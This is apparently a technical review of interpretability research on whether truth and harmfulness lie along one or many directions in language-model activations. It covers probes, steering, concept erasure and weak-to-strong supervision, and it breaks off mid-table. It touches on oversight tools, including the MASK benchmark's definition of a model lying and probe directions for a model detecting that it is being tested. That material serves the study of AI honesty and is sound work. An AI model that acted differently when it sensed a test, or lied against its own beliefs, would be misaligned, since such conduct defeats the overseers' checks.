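# Truth and harm as directions inside language models: is truth more unified, and does that make honesty easier to elicit with weak labels?

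## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model, the technology behind today's chatbots, is a neural network that learns to predict text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers have learned to use these numbers to identify properties of the sentence, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. This interests developers because they want models to be honest and harmless, and a model's statements about itself are poor evidence of either.

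Some research suggests that language models represent truth along one direction, or two when negated sentences are included, and that the same directions work across topics such as geography and chemistry. Other work suggests that harm is less unified, with fraud and self-harm, for example, represented along different directions. If so, should a few imperfect labels be enough to elicit honesty from a model, but not harmlessness?

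The argument for "yes" is that labelled statements about geography would be enough to identify a truth direction that works for every other topic, and mistakes in some of the labels would partly cancel. Harm would need labels for each kind, because labelled requests about counterfeiting would identify a direction for counterfeiting but not for poisons or stalking. Nobody seems to have tested this argument directly. The closest work is *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), which trains detectors for truth and for harmful requests on the same 20 models, with 32 to a million labels. It varies the number of labels but does not set out to vary their quality.

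### Activations and directions

A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in the words that decide their label. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) pairs "The city of Toronto is in Canada", which is true, with "The city of Chicago is in Canada", which is false. For harm, Wu and Wei pair the request "tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home" with a harmless one about stage money. A single pair proves little, because Toronto and Chicago differ in many ways that don't affect whether the sentence is true. Over many pairs, those other differences may cancel out.

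A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called the token's activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, this vector has 3,584 entries. A token's activation can include information from all the tokens before it, so the last few positions tend to carry information about the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark therefore read the activation at the closing punctuation mark, after the model has processed both the city and the country.

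Each activation can be treated as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. A direction is a unit vector $v$ in that space, and the score of an activation $x$ along it is the dot product $v \cdot x$. If truth is a direction, the score rises from the Chicago sentence to the Toronto sentence, and from a false statement to a true one on any other subject.

A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions, $a_1 v_1 + \dots + a_k v_k$, and its dimension is the number of independent directions among them. Calling truth low-dimensional means that a very small $k$ is enough to capture the difference between true and false in every context. If harm is many-directional, the arrow from the stage-money request to the banknote request points in a different direction from, for example, the arrow from a question about repairing locks to a request for help with a burglary.

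### Probes, steering and AUROC

A linear probe is a classifier that scores activations along a direction which it has learned from labelled examples. Researchers mostly use one of two recipes. Logistic regression adjusts the direction until it separates the two classes as well as possible. Difference in means involves no fitting at all:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ is the average activation on the true statements (or the harmful requests), and $\mu^{-}$ is the average on the false statements (or the harmless requests). Dividing $\theta$ by its length gives the unit vector. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that with paired data, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair have in common.

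Logistic regression and difference in means can find different directions in the same data. Marks and Tegmark describe a hypothetical case in which truth runs along one direction and an unrelated feature, perhaps city size, runs along another that is not at a right angle to it. Logistic regression will then tilt away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the unrelated feature. The tilted direction may classify statements better, but it is a less accurate estimate of the truth direction. Difference in means stays on the truth direction, provided that city size varies independently of truth in the data. Any "truth direction" therefore depends on the method and dataset used to find it, and so does any claim about how many directions a concept has.

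Transfer is how well a probe trained on one dataset works on another. A researcher might train on statements about cities and test on statements about companies, or change the polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Changing the polarity can expose a probe that has learned only that Toronto and Canada go together. Such a probe would do well on affirmative statements but label "The city of Toronto is not in Canada" as true.

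The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 5, 4 and 2, and three false statements the scores 3, 1 and 0. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe separates the two classes but ranks them in reverse, as the Toronto–Canada probe would on negated statements.

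Bajwa and Poesio use AUROC instead of the more familiar accuracy. Accuracy depends on a threshold, the score above which the probe counts a statement as true, and no threshold is comparable between recipes or between familiar and unfamiliar data. But AUROC measures only the order of the scores, so a probe can have an excellent AUROC on a new topic and still misclassify half of the statements if all the scores have shifted above the threshold. Wu and Wei report 1 − AUROC, the distance from a perfect score, and call it probe error.

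In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, then looks for a change in the output. Bajwa and Poesio scale each direction so that adding it once moves the average example without the behaviour to the average example with it, which makes different directions comparable. If adding the truth direction while the model processes the Chicago sentence leads it to label that sentence true, the model evidently uses the direction. A probe alone cannot establish this because it only reads the activations, which can contain information that has no effect on what the model does.

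### Weak labels and salience

All of this depends on labels, and good ones are not always available. Weak labels may be noisy or incomplete, may cover only the easy cases, or may come from a supervisor less capable than the model that learns from them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) turned that last kind into a research programme in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI. They were worried about future models whose work people cannot reliably check, such as a model that writes a million lines of intricate code that may not be safe to run. Since no such model was available, they studied an analogous setup in which a small model takes the place of the human supervisor.

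The procedure begins with a small model that learns a task from correct labels and then labels fresh examples, mistakes included. A much larger model trains on those labels. A second copy of the larger model trains on correct labels, to show what it could have done with proper supervision. The result is a fraction, the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

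Suppose the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the ceiling is 80%. The large model has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the small model and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of zero means the large model did no better than the small one.

Training rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, so it is not obvious why the fraction should ever be above zero. Burns and colleagues argue that a strong model already has good representations of many relevant tasks from its earlier training on text, so the weak supervisor only has to elicit what the model already knows by indicating which task is intended. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student outperforms its supervisor in this way.

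How well a student model learns from weak labels depends heavily on the kind of mistakes in them. Burns and colleagues point out that a weak model's errors depend on the example, which makes them harder to deal with than random noise. A small model that guesses about obscure cities makes nearly random errors, but one that labels every negated statement false follows a consistent rule, which the student can learn. Similarly, a supervisor that flags any mention of printing money will mark the stage-money question as harmful every time.

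The student should presumably do best when the intended concept is easier to learn than the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues had the intuition that weak-to-strong generalization might be feasible when the concept is "salient" to the strong model. They suggested one possible measure, how well a linear probe can recover the concept, and listed a good definition of salience as an open problem. Marks and Tegmark use the word more narrowly, for a feature along whose direction the data vary a great deal. For comparing truth with harm, relative salience matters most, meaning how strongly a feature shows in the activations compared with the other features in the same data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examines cases where a feature such as political stance competes with factual correctness. If a handful of labels fit both features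 equally well, a learning method cannot use them to determine which feature is intended.

Salience and dimension are different, although they are conflated in the argument for easy honesty. A concept could be represented weakly along a single direction, or strongly along each of a dozen. The theory that comes closest to linking the two is in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026). In its mathematical model, the strong network starts with a small subspace for each task that contains the right direction, and training on the weak model's outputs has to find that direction. The dimension of the subspace affects how many examples the network needs. But the model has one correct direction among several candidates, whereas the claim about harm is that several directions are correct, each for its own kind of harm. It is unclear how much of the theory applies to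 that case.

### Truth and honesty, harmfulness and refusal

Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean the factual correctness of a statement, so "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is false whoever says it. A speaker is honest when they say what they represent as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes this difference testable. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt encourages a lie, provided the model answers related questions consistently. Accuracy measures whether that belief matches the facts. Lying is making a statement that contradicts the belief, with the intent that somebody accept it.

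On these definitions, a model that says Chicago is in Canada whenever anyone asks is inaccurate but honest. A model that says Chicago is in Illinois when asked directly, but in Canada when a client wants that in a brochure, is accurate but lying. A probe for truth could separate the Toronto sentence from the Chicago sentence in both models. Honesty also requires the model's own assertions to follow whatever the probe detects, and separating the two sentences does not show that they do.

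Harm needs a similar distinction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmfulness, the model's internal judgment that a request is harmful, from refusal, the behaviour of declining it. The two usually occur together, as when the model declines to help with the banknotes and answers the question about stage money. A dataset with only such cases cannot show whether a probe has found harmfulness or refusal, because either would separate the classes.

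Zhao and colleagues therefore also collect harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it accepts. In another test, they append a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if it could and "No" if it could not. A general push towards refusing should then make "No" more likely, while a change towards judging the request harmful should make "Certainly" more likely.

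Harmlessness, the trait developers actually want, means not giving harmful help. Refusal is only one part of it. A model can refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, and it can avoid giving harmful help without refusing, by answering a safer version of the question.

The proposed explanation starts from truth and harmfulness, which researchers look for in activations, and ends at honesty and harmlessness, which are traits of conduct. It joins two literatures that mostly do not cite each other's results for this purpose. Marks and Tegmark choose simple, uncontroversial statements so that their labels are nearly as clean as possible. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) explains the success of weak supervision by the internal representations of the weak and strong models. It cites Marks and Tegmark, but as an example of the common practice of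 training a linear classifier on fixed activations. Awano and Suzuki borrow from empirical work the premise that models encode concepts in low-dimensional subspaces, but they give every task a subspace of the same dimension, which leaves out the difference that is supposed to make honesty easier to elicit.

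## How to measure whether a concept has one direction or several

A researcher might train one truth probe on statements about cities and another on statements about chemistry, or one harm probe on fraud and another on poisons. There are several ways to test whether the two probes have found the same thing, and they can give opposite answers on the same activations. Two probes can point in nearly opposite directions and still classify examples alike, or they can fail on each other's data even though a single direction would have worked for both datasets.

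### Transfer between all pairs of domains

The most direct method is to train a probe on each domain, test it on every domain, and tabulate the AUROCs with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) does this with datasets ranging from definitions and facts about fictional characters to lies that a model tells to please a user. If truth lay along one direction that every probe found, every entry would be close to 1. If each domain had an unrelated direction, the diagonal would be high and everything else close to 0.5.

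A probe can fail to transfer between datasets even if truth has a single direction, so failed transfer does not by itself show that truth has several. Marks and Tegmark describe how this can happen when a second feature correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another. Their example is "close association", the feature that misled the Toronto–Canada probe. Suppose truth is the first coordinate of an activation and close association is the second. True affirmative statements pair closely associated words, so going from false to true shifts the average activation by (1, 1). True negated statements, such as "Beijing is not in Canada", pair unrelated words, so the shift is (1, −1).

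A difference-in-means probe trained on the affirmative statements has the direction (1, 1). On negated statements, the average scores of true and false statements differ by 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5. The probe fails to transfer even though the direction (1, 0) separates true from false in both datasets. Training on the affirmative statements doesn't isolate that direction because truth and association always vary together in them.

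Conversely, good transfer can hide directions that are specific to one topic. Suppose harmful requests about fraud differ from harmless ones by (3, 1, 0), and harmful requests about poisons by (3, 0, 1). The fraud probe separates the two class averages by 10 on fraud and by 9 on poisons. It transfers almost perfectly because a probe needs only one direction that works, and both topics share the first coordinate. The transfer table doesn't show that the second coordinate belongs only to fraud and the third only to poisons.

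A probe that transfers between datasets may be detecting something other than the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained ordinary probes for 148 objects, such as horses, on the activations of an image-recognition network. For each object, they collected pictures that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it, then trained a second probe to pick out those pictures. Although trained without any examples of their objects, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting them, against 81% for the ordinary probes. Much of the ordinary probes' accuracy presumably came from things that often appear with the object, such as fields and fences in pictures of horses. A probe for harmful requests could similarly rely on style, for example if the harmful requests in its dataset are blunter than the harmless ones.

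### Cosine between probe directions

One can compare the probes' directions instead of testing the probes on each other's data. The cosine between directions $u$ and $v$ is $u \cdot v$ divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Both ends of this scale need a reference point, and the one at the bottom is chance. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses the fact that the cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. With the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B, that standard deviation is about 0.017. A cosine of 0.2 is then 12 standard deviations above chance, so two directions can be "significantly aligned" and still be 78 degrees apart.

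The highest cosine to expect between two directions is the one that two estimates of the same direction would reach, which may be far below 1. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) fits probes with 2,049 parameters to 64 examples. Many different directions will separate so few points, so a probe can be accurate while its direction is mostly noise. It therefore refits each probe 200 times on resampled data and accepts a direction only if the refitted directions have an average cosine above 0.8 with the original.

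Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, gives an example of why this matters. Kuli computed directions for emotions in Moshi, a speech model, using recordings from ten speakers. The "angry" direction from half of the speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with the "angry" direction from the other half, and 0.60 with the other half's "surprise" direction. Between these two groups of speakers, "angry" was therefore almost as similar to "surprise" as it was to itself.

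The wording of prompts can change a direction more than the choice of examples does. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to capture whether a model detects that it is being tested. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, then applied every pairing to the same tasks. Directions from the same pair of wordings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, and only 27% of the variance in direction was common to all wordings. A cosine of 0.4 between the directions for fraud and poisons would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing the cosine between directions from two phrasings of the fraud data.

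### Mahalanobis cosine

Ordinary cosine also gives every dimension equal weight, whether or not the activations vary along it. This is a serious problem in language models. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues studied, activations have 8,192 dimensions, but the data effectively varied along fewer than 100. Two probes can differ greatly along the remaining thousands with hardly any effect on their scores.

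Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by weighting the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain:

$$\cos_\Sigma(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}}$$

This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, so $\Sigma = \text{diag}(100, 1)$, and the probes are $u = (1, 3)$ and $v = (1, -3)$. The ordinary cosine is

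$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 3 \times (-3)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = -0.8,$$

so the directions are 143 degrees apart. The Mahalanobis cosine is

$$\frac{100 \times 1 - 1 \times 9}{\sqrt{109}\,\sqrt{109}} = \frac{91}{109} \approx 0.83.$$

The coordinate on which the probes agree contributes 100 to the variance of each probe's score, and the one on which they disagree contributes 9. The probes will therefore rank most examples in much the same order, even though their directions are nearly opposite.

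Across pairs of truth datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine between a probe and the test domain's own probe predicts transfer AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain this by relating both quantities to $s$, the gap between the probe's average scores on the two classes of the test domain, measured in within-class standard deviations. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, the AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the two classes are also equally common and the domain's own probe separates them very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$.

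At $s = 1$, these formulas give an AUROC of 0.76 and a cosine of 0.45. At $s = 2$, they give 0.92 and 0.71. Both values level off at a similar rate as $s$ grows, so their relationship is nearly linear, with AUROC roughly equal to 0.5 plus 0.56 times the cosine.

The straight-line fit depends on how the probes and covariance are computed. $R^2$ fell to 0.79 when Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used difference in means for the probes instead of logistic regression, and to 0.83 when they used within-class covariance instead of the full covariance. Mahalanobis cosine also needs labelled data from the test domain, because it compares a probe with that domain's own probe. Anyone with those labels could compute the first probe's AUROC on the data directly. Mahalanobis cosine therefore helps explain a transfer table but doesn't add independent evidence. Like the table, it also can't show that the probes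 have found truth. If the coordinate with a variance of 100 were prompt length, two probes could agree closely without either having found truth.

### Effective rank of the stacked directions

With 55 categories of harm there are 1,485 pairs to compare, so a single summary is tempting. Stack the $n$ directions as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition. This finds the component that captures as much of all the directions as possible, then the best component at right angles to it, and so on. The square of each singular value $\sigma_i$ is the component's "energy", its share of the directions' total squared length. Effective rank is the number of components needed to reach a chosen fraction $\tau$ of the energy:

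$$K = \min\left\{ m : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i^2} \ge \tau \right\}$$

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) applied this formula to probes for 55 categories of harm, each contrasting one category with the same set of harmless prompts. Sharing that set across probes can make several directions look like one.

Suppose the direction for each of 55 harm categories is the sum of a shared offset of length 5 and a separate part of length 1, which is at right angles to the offset and to every other category's part. Each direction has a squared length of 25 + 1 = 26, so the total energy is 55 × 26 = 1,430. The first component captures 55 × 25 = 1,375 from the offset and 1 from the average of the separate parts, for a total of 1,376, or about 96% of the energy. At a threshold of 95%, the effective rank is 1, and harm seems to have a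 single direction even though every category has a part of its own.

Raising the threshold to 99% changes the effective rank of these 55 directions from 1 to 41. Subtracting the average direction first and using the 95% threshold gives 52. An effective rank reported at only one threshold is therefore close to meaningless.

The shared offset may not be harm. A difference-in-means direction runs from the average benign prompt to the average prompt in a category. If the benign prompts are all instructions and the harmful ones are all questions, every direction includes the difference between instructions and questions. The directions would look alike even if the categories had nothing in common. If the averages of two categories and the benign set are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions from the benign average are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine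 of 0.5. With 55 categories spaced this way, the first component has 51% of the energy.

The first component's share of the energy can easily mislead, as Kuli's four emotion directions show. Kuli computed all four by subtracting the same neutral recordings, and the first component had 61–64% of the energy. Four emotions equally distant from one another and from neutral would produce 62.5% by geometry alone, so the percentage is no evidence of a shared emotional feature. The cosines are better evidence because they were uneven, with anger, happiness and surprise close together and sadness far from all three. However, Kuli estimated that about a third of the apparent similarity came from using the same speakers.

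The best remedy is to give each category its own benign prompts, as in the minimal pair of banknotes and stage money. A useful control is to compute the effective rank for 55 harmless topics, such as gardening and chess, against the same benign set. If that is also 1, the result for harm is not evidence of anything specific to harm. Sampling noise has the opposite effect and makes categories look more distinct than they are. With ten prompts per category, as Shah and colleagues had, each average contains chance variation that points in a nearly unrelated direction for every category and can be mistaken for the category's "own part". Computing each direction separately from two halves of the data would help to distinguish this noise from real differences between categories.

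### One probe for all domains

Pairwise transfer can fail even when a shared direction exists, so the next step is to train one probe on all the domains together. In the example with truth and association, pooling affirmative and negated statements averages the shifts (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (1, 0), which cancels the association. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that probes trained on factual statements did little better than chance on lies told to please a user, but that a probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on single domains had failed to find it.

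This conclusion is right in the sense that one direction was enough to classify all the data, but that doesn't show that the domains share a feature. Imagine ten domains, each of which separates true from false along its own direction, at right angles to the rest. Adding up the ten directions gives a probe that works for every domain, because the sum includes each domain's own direction. The other nine directions add noise. If the noise is equal in all directions and each domain's own probe puts the class averages 10 standard deviations apart, the summed probe puts them $10/\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ apart, which still gives an AUROC of about 0.99. A space with thousands of dimensions can easily contain this many directions at right angles. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why their general direction was good for detection but not for steering.

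A stricter test is to leave one domain out of the training data and test on it. With ten domains, the sum of nine unrelated directions would score 0.5 on the tenth, whereas a shared feature would score higher. This test also better fits the argument about weak labels, which assumes that some domains have no labels.

### Erasing directions and retraining

To find out whether a concept has more than one direction, one can delete a direction and check whether a new probe still works. The best-known procedure is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*:

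1. Train a linear classifier on the activations and take its direction $w$.
2. Remove each activation's component along it: $x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w$.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations. Its direction will be at right angles to all the earlier ones.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

The number of rounds needed to remove a concept can be much larger than the number of directions it has. Ravfogel and colleagues needed 35 rounds to bring a linear classifier of male- and female-biased words from 100% accuracy to 49.3%, and wrote that dozens to hundreds of directions span the "gender subspace". But *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) achieved comparable protection with a single projection, by removing the direction between the class averages, so most of the 35 rounds were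 a product of the method. A classifier's direction mixes the concept with other features, as *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found even in a set-up designed to favour a pure probe. Removing that mixture leaves some of the concept behind for the next round.

*LEACE* (2023), named after its method of least-squares concept erasure, explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses, exactly when all classes have the same average activation. For a true/false label, it is therefore sufficient to close one gap, between two averages. LEACE does so with the smallest possible change to the activations:

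1. Whiten the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
2. Find the direction between the class averages in the whitened space and project it out.
3. Undo the rescaling.

In one formula, with $W$ for the whitening matrix, $W^{+}$ for its (pseudo)inverse, $P$ for the projection onto the direction to be removed and $\mu$ for the average activation:

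$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

The number of dimensions that LEACE or INLP removes to erase a concept is not the number of directions the concept has. In a test with 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still hadn't finished. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, LEACE removes at most one direction for a two-class label, so it would remove one for "harmful" whether harm had one direction or 55.

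Erasure is informative when the labels come from one domain and the test from another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues erase one kind of truth with LEACE, retrain all the probes and fill in the transfer table again. If truth about chemistry had exactly the same direction as truth about geography, a chemistry probe retrained after erasing geography would do no better than chance, so a probe that still works shows that chemistry has a direction geography doesn't share.

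The difference that remains after projecting out one domain's direction may be small. In the earlier example, fraud shifted activations by (3, 1, 0) and poisons by (3, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Projecting out the fraud direction shortens the poisons shift from 3.16 to 1.38. If the classes were far apart before the projection, a new probe could still separate them almost perfectly, and the two domains would seem more separate than they are.

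Erasing a concept from pooled data can also leave it recoverable within each subset. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be unrecoverable across a whole set of professions but recoverable among nurses. With truth and association as the two axes, the pooled direction is (1, 0). Removing it leaves shifts of (0, 1) for affirmative statements and (0, −1) for negated ones. These shifts cancel when pooled but still separate true from false within each polarity.

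Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues separate general directions from domain-specific ones with a procedure they call Stratified INLP. They first run INLP on all domains together, which gives a series of general directions. After removing those, they run it again on each domain separately. A direction from the second stage counts as specific if it classifies well in its own domain and close to chance in the others. This is the most direct way to show that general and specific directions coexist, a possibility that transfer results can't rule out, whether good or bad. However, the procedure only finds linear information. After INLP had reduced a linear gender classifier to guessing, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy.

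### Steering as a test of causal use

All these methods find information in the activations. Steering tests whether the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark ask a model to label Spanish–English translations as true or false, and measure the average difference between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". Call this $D^{+}$ for true statements, $D^{-}$ for false ones, and $D^{-}_{*}$ for false ones after adding the truth direction. The normalized indirect effect is

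$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D^{-}_{*} - D^{-}}{D^{+} - D^{-}}$$

A value of 0 means steering had no effect, and a value of 1 means the model labelled false statements as true with the same confidence as true statements. In Llama-2-13B, a logistic regression direction learned from statements about cities scored 0.13, and the difference-in-means direction from the same statements scored 0.77. The two directions classified the translations with very similar accuracy.

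Successful steering doesn't prove that a direction represents the concept it is named after. Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference-in-means direction from text with no factual content, contrasting likely with unlikely words. Steering with it scored 0.70, although it was a poor classifier of truth in general. Among the translations, true statements also tend to be more probable, so steering along a truth direction or a probability direction could have the same effect. A better test would use statements for which the true ones don't tend to be more probable, such as negated statements.

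A natural way to count directions is to steer across domains, for example by adding the fraud direction while the model reads a harmless question about poisons. If the model then treats the question as harmful, fraud and poisons share something that it uses. But different directions can have similar effects. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares steering vectors built in different ways in three models. Some pairs had cosines within 0.04 of zero but comparable effects on behaviour.

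Interventions need controls because almost any interference with a model will change its output. *LEACE* reports that erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24. Using that method alone would have overstated how much the model relies on parts of speech, because the method also damaged unrelated features.

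### Which measure answers which question

Whether labels from a few domains are enough for honesty depends mainly on whether probes trained on those domains transfer to domains left out of training. Harm needs labels of every kind only if probes fail on categories left out of training, even after training on many other categories with matched benign prompts. Low cosines between the directions for different categories are not enough to show this.

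| Question | Measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Will a probe for one domain work on another? | Transfer table | Whether a better direction exists, and what the probe has learned |
| Are two directions the same? | Cosine, next to the cosine between two estimates of one domain | Whether the probes classify alike |
| Do two probes score this dataset alike? | Mahalanobis cosine | Whether they agree because of the concept |
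| How much do many directions have in common? | Effective rank at several thresholds, with matched benign sets | Whether the common part is the concept |
| Can one direction serve every domain? | Joint probe | Whether it is a shared feature or a sum of separate ones |
| Will that direction work on a new domain? | Joint probe with one domain left out | Whether domains nobody has tested would behave the same way |
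| Does a domain have information of its own? | Erasing the shared directions and retraining | How large that part is, and whether the model uses it |
| Does the model use the direction? | Steering, with random directions as a control | What the direction means |

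## Truth across topics and negated statements

Early truth probes could fail when a statement contained the word "not". In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to label statements true or false from a language model's activations. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes did not generalize to negated statements. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) had similar trouble. It looks for a direction that separates the activations of paired statements with opposite truth values, without labels for which one is true. These probes had probably learned something that was merely correlated with truth in their training data, such as which words go together.

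### Simple statements in Llama 2

A probe can also fail because the model hasn't learned the facts. To avoid this, Marks and Tegmark used statements whose truth or falsehood their models, from Meta's Llama 2 family, had very likely learned. Each of their main datasets uses one sentence template and covers one topic, such as cities, Spanish vocabulary, or comparisons like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other datasets negate these statements with "not", or join two of them with "and" or "or". For harder tests, they added almost 38,000 messier claims from earlier research.

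Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect a model's verdict on a statement. They ran the model on a prompt ending with the Toronto sentence and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the same prompt with Chicago instead, swapping in one saved activation at a time. Swaps changed the verdict in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on the activations at the end of the statement, which seemed most likely to represent its truth.

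They called their difference-in-means classifier a mass-mean probe. On data like its training data, the probe multiplies the direction by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which tilts the decision boundary much as logistic regression would. On new datasets, it uses the direction unchanged.

Probes transferred well between topics in the larger models. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons, using both "larger than" and "smaller than", correctly labelled over 95% of the statements about Spanish translations. This held for mass-mean probes, logistic regression and CCS. The two sets of statements have little in common except that each statement is true or false.

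Negated statements help to distinguish probes that detect truth from probes that only detect probable text. Among the Spanish translations, a statement's truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to it, but among the negated translations the correlation was −0.89. A probe trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated. Truth probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements did much better, so the models represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

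The directions also affected the models' answers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, steering with a mass-mean direction learned from statements about cities and their negations had a normalized indirect effect of 0.85 on false translations. An effect of 1 would mean that the model labelled them true as confidently as it did true statements. Logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33. In the same model, adding "smaller than" statements to the training data of a probe trained on "larger than" statements improved its accuracy on translations but reduced its steering effect from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

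Their statements were too uncontroversial to distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was also roughly at right angles to the one that did so for their negations, whereas a single truth direction would have worked for both.

### The two-direction model

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with a second direction. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Ignoring noise, an activation is

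$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for statements with that topic and polarity. The general direction $t_G$ works the same way in every sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ reverses when the sentence is negated. Substituting the two values of $p$ gives

$$a_{\text{affirmative}} = \mu + \tau\,(t_G + t_P), \qquad a_{\text{negated}} = \mu + \tau\,(t_G - t_P)$$

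Affirmative statements therefore separate along the sum of the two directions, and negated ones along the difference. A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along $t_G + t_P$. When it scores negated statements, the gap between the average true statement and the average false one is

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot 2\,(t_G - t_P) = 2\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

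If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe is at chance. If $t_P$ is longer, the gap is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. The angle between $t_G$ and $t_P$ doesn't affect the gap, because the terms containing $t_G \cdot t_P$ cancel. The angle does matter for the remedy, because if the two are at right angles, $t_G$ alone separates true from false by the same amount in both polarities.

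Finding $t_G$ takes labelled statements of both kinds. Adding the difference-in-means directions from the two kinds cancels $t_P$, and subtracting them leaves only $t_P$.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. The direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it nearly always scored false negated statements above true ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ were at right angles, $t_P$ must have been about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$.

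Vicidomini calls $t_P$ the polarity direction, but in datasets like these it may have little to do with polarity, or with truth. The product $\tau p$ has a simpler meaning:

| Statement | $\tau$ (truth) | $p$ (polarity) | $\tau p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
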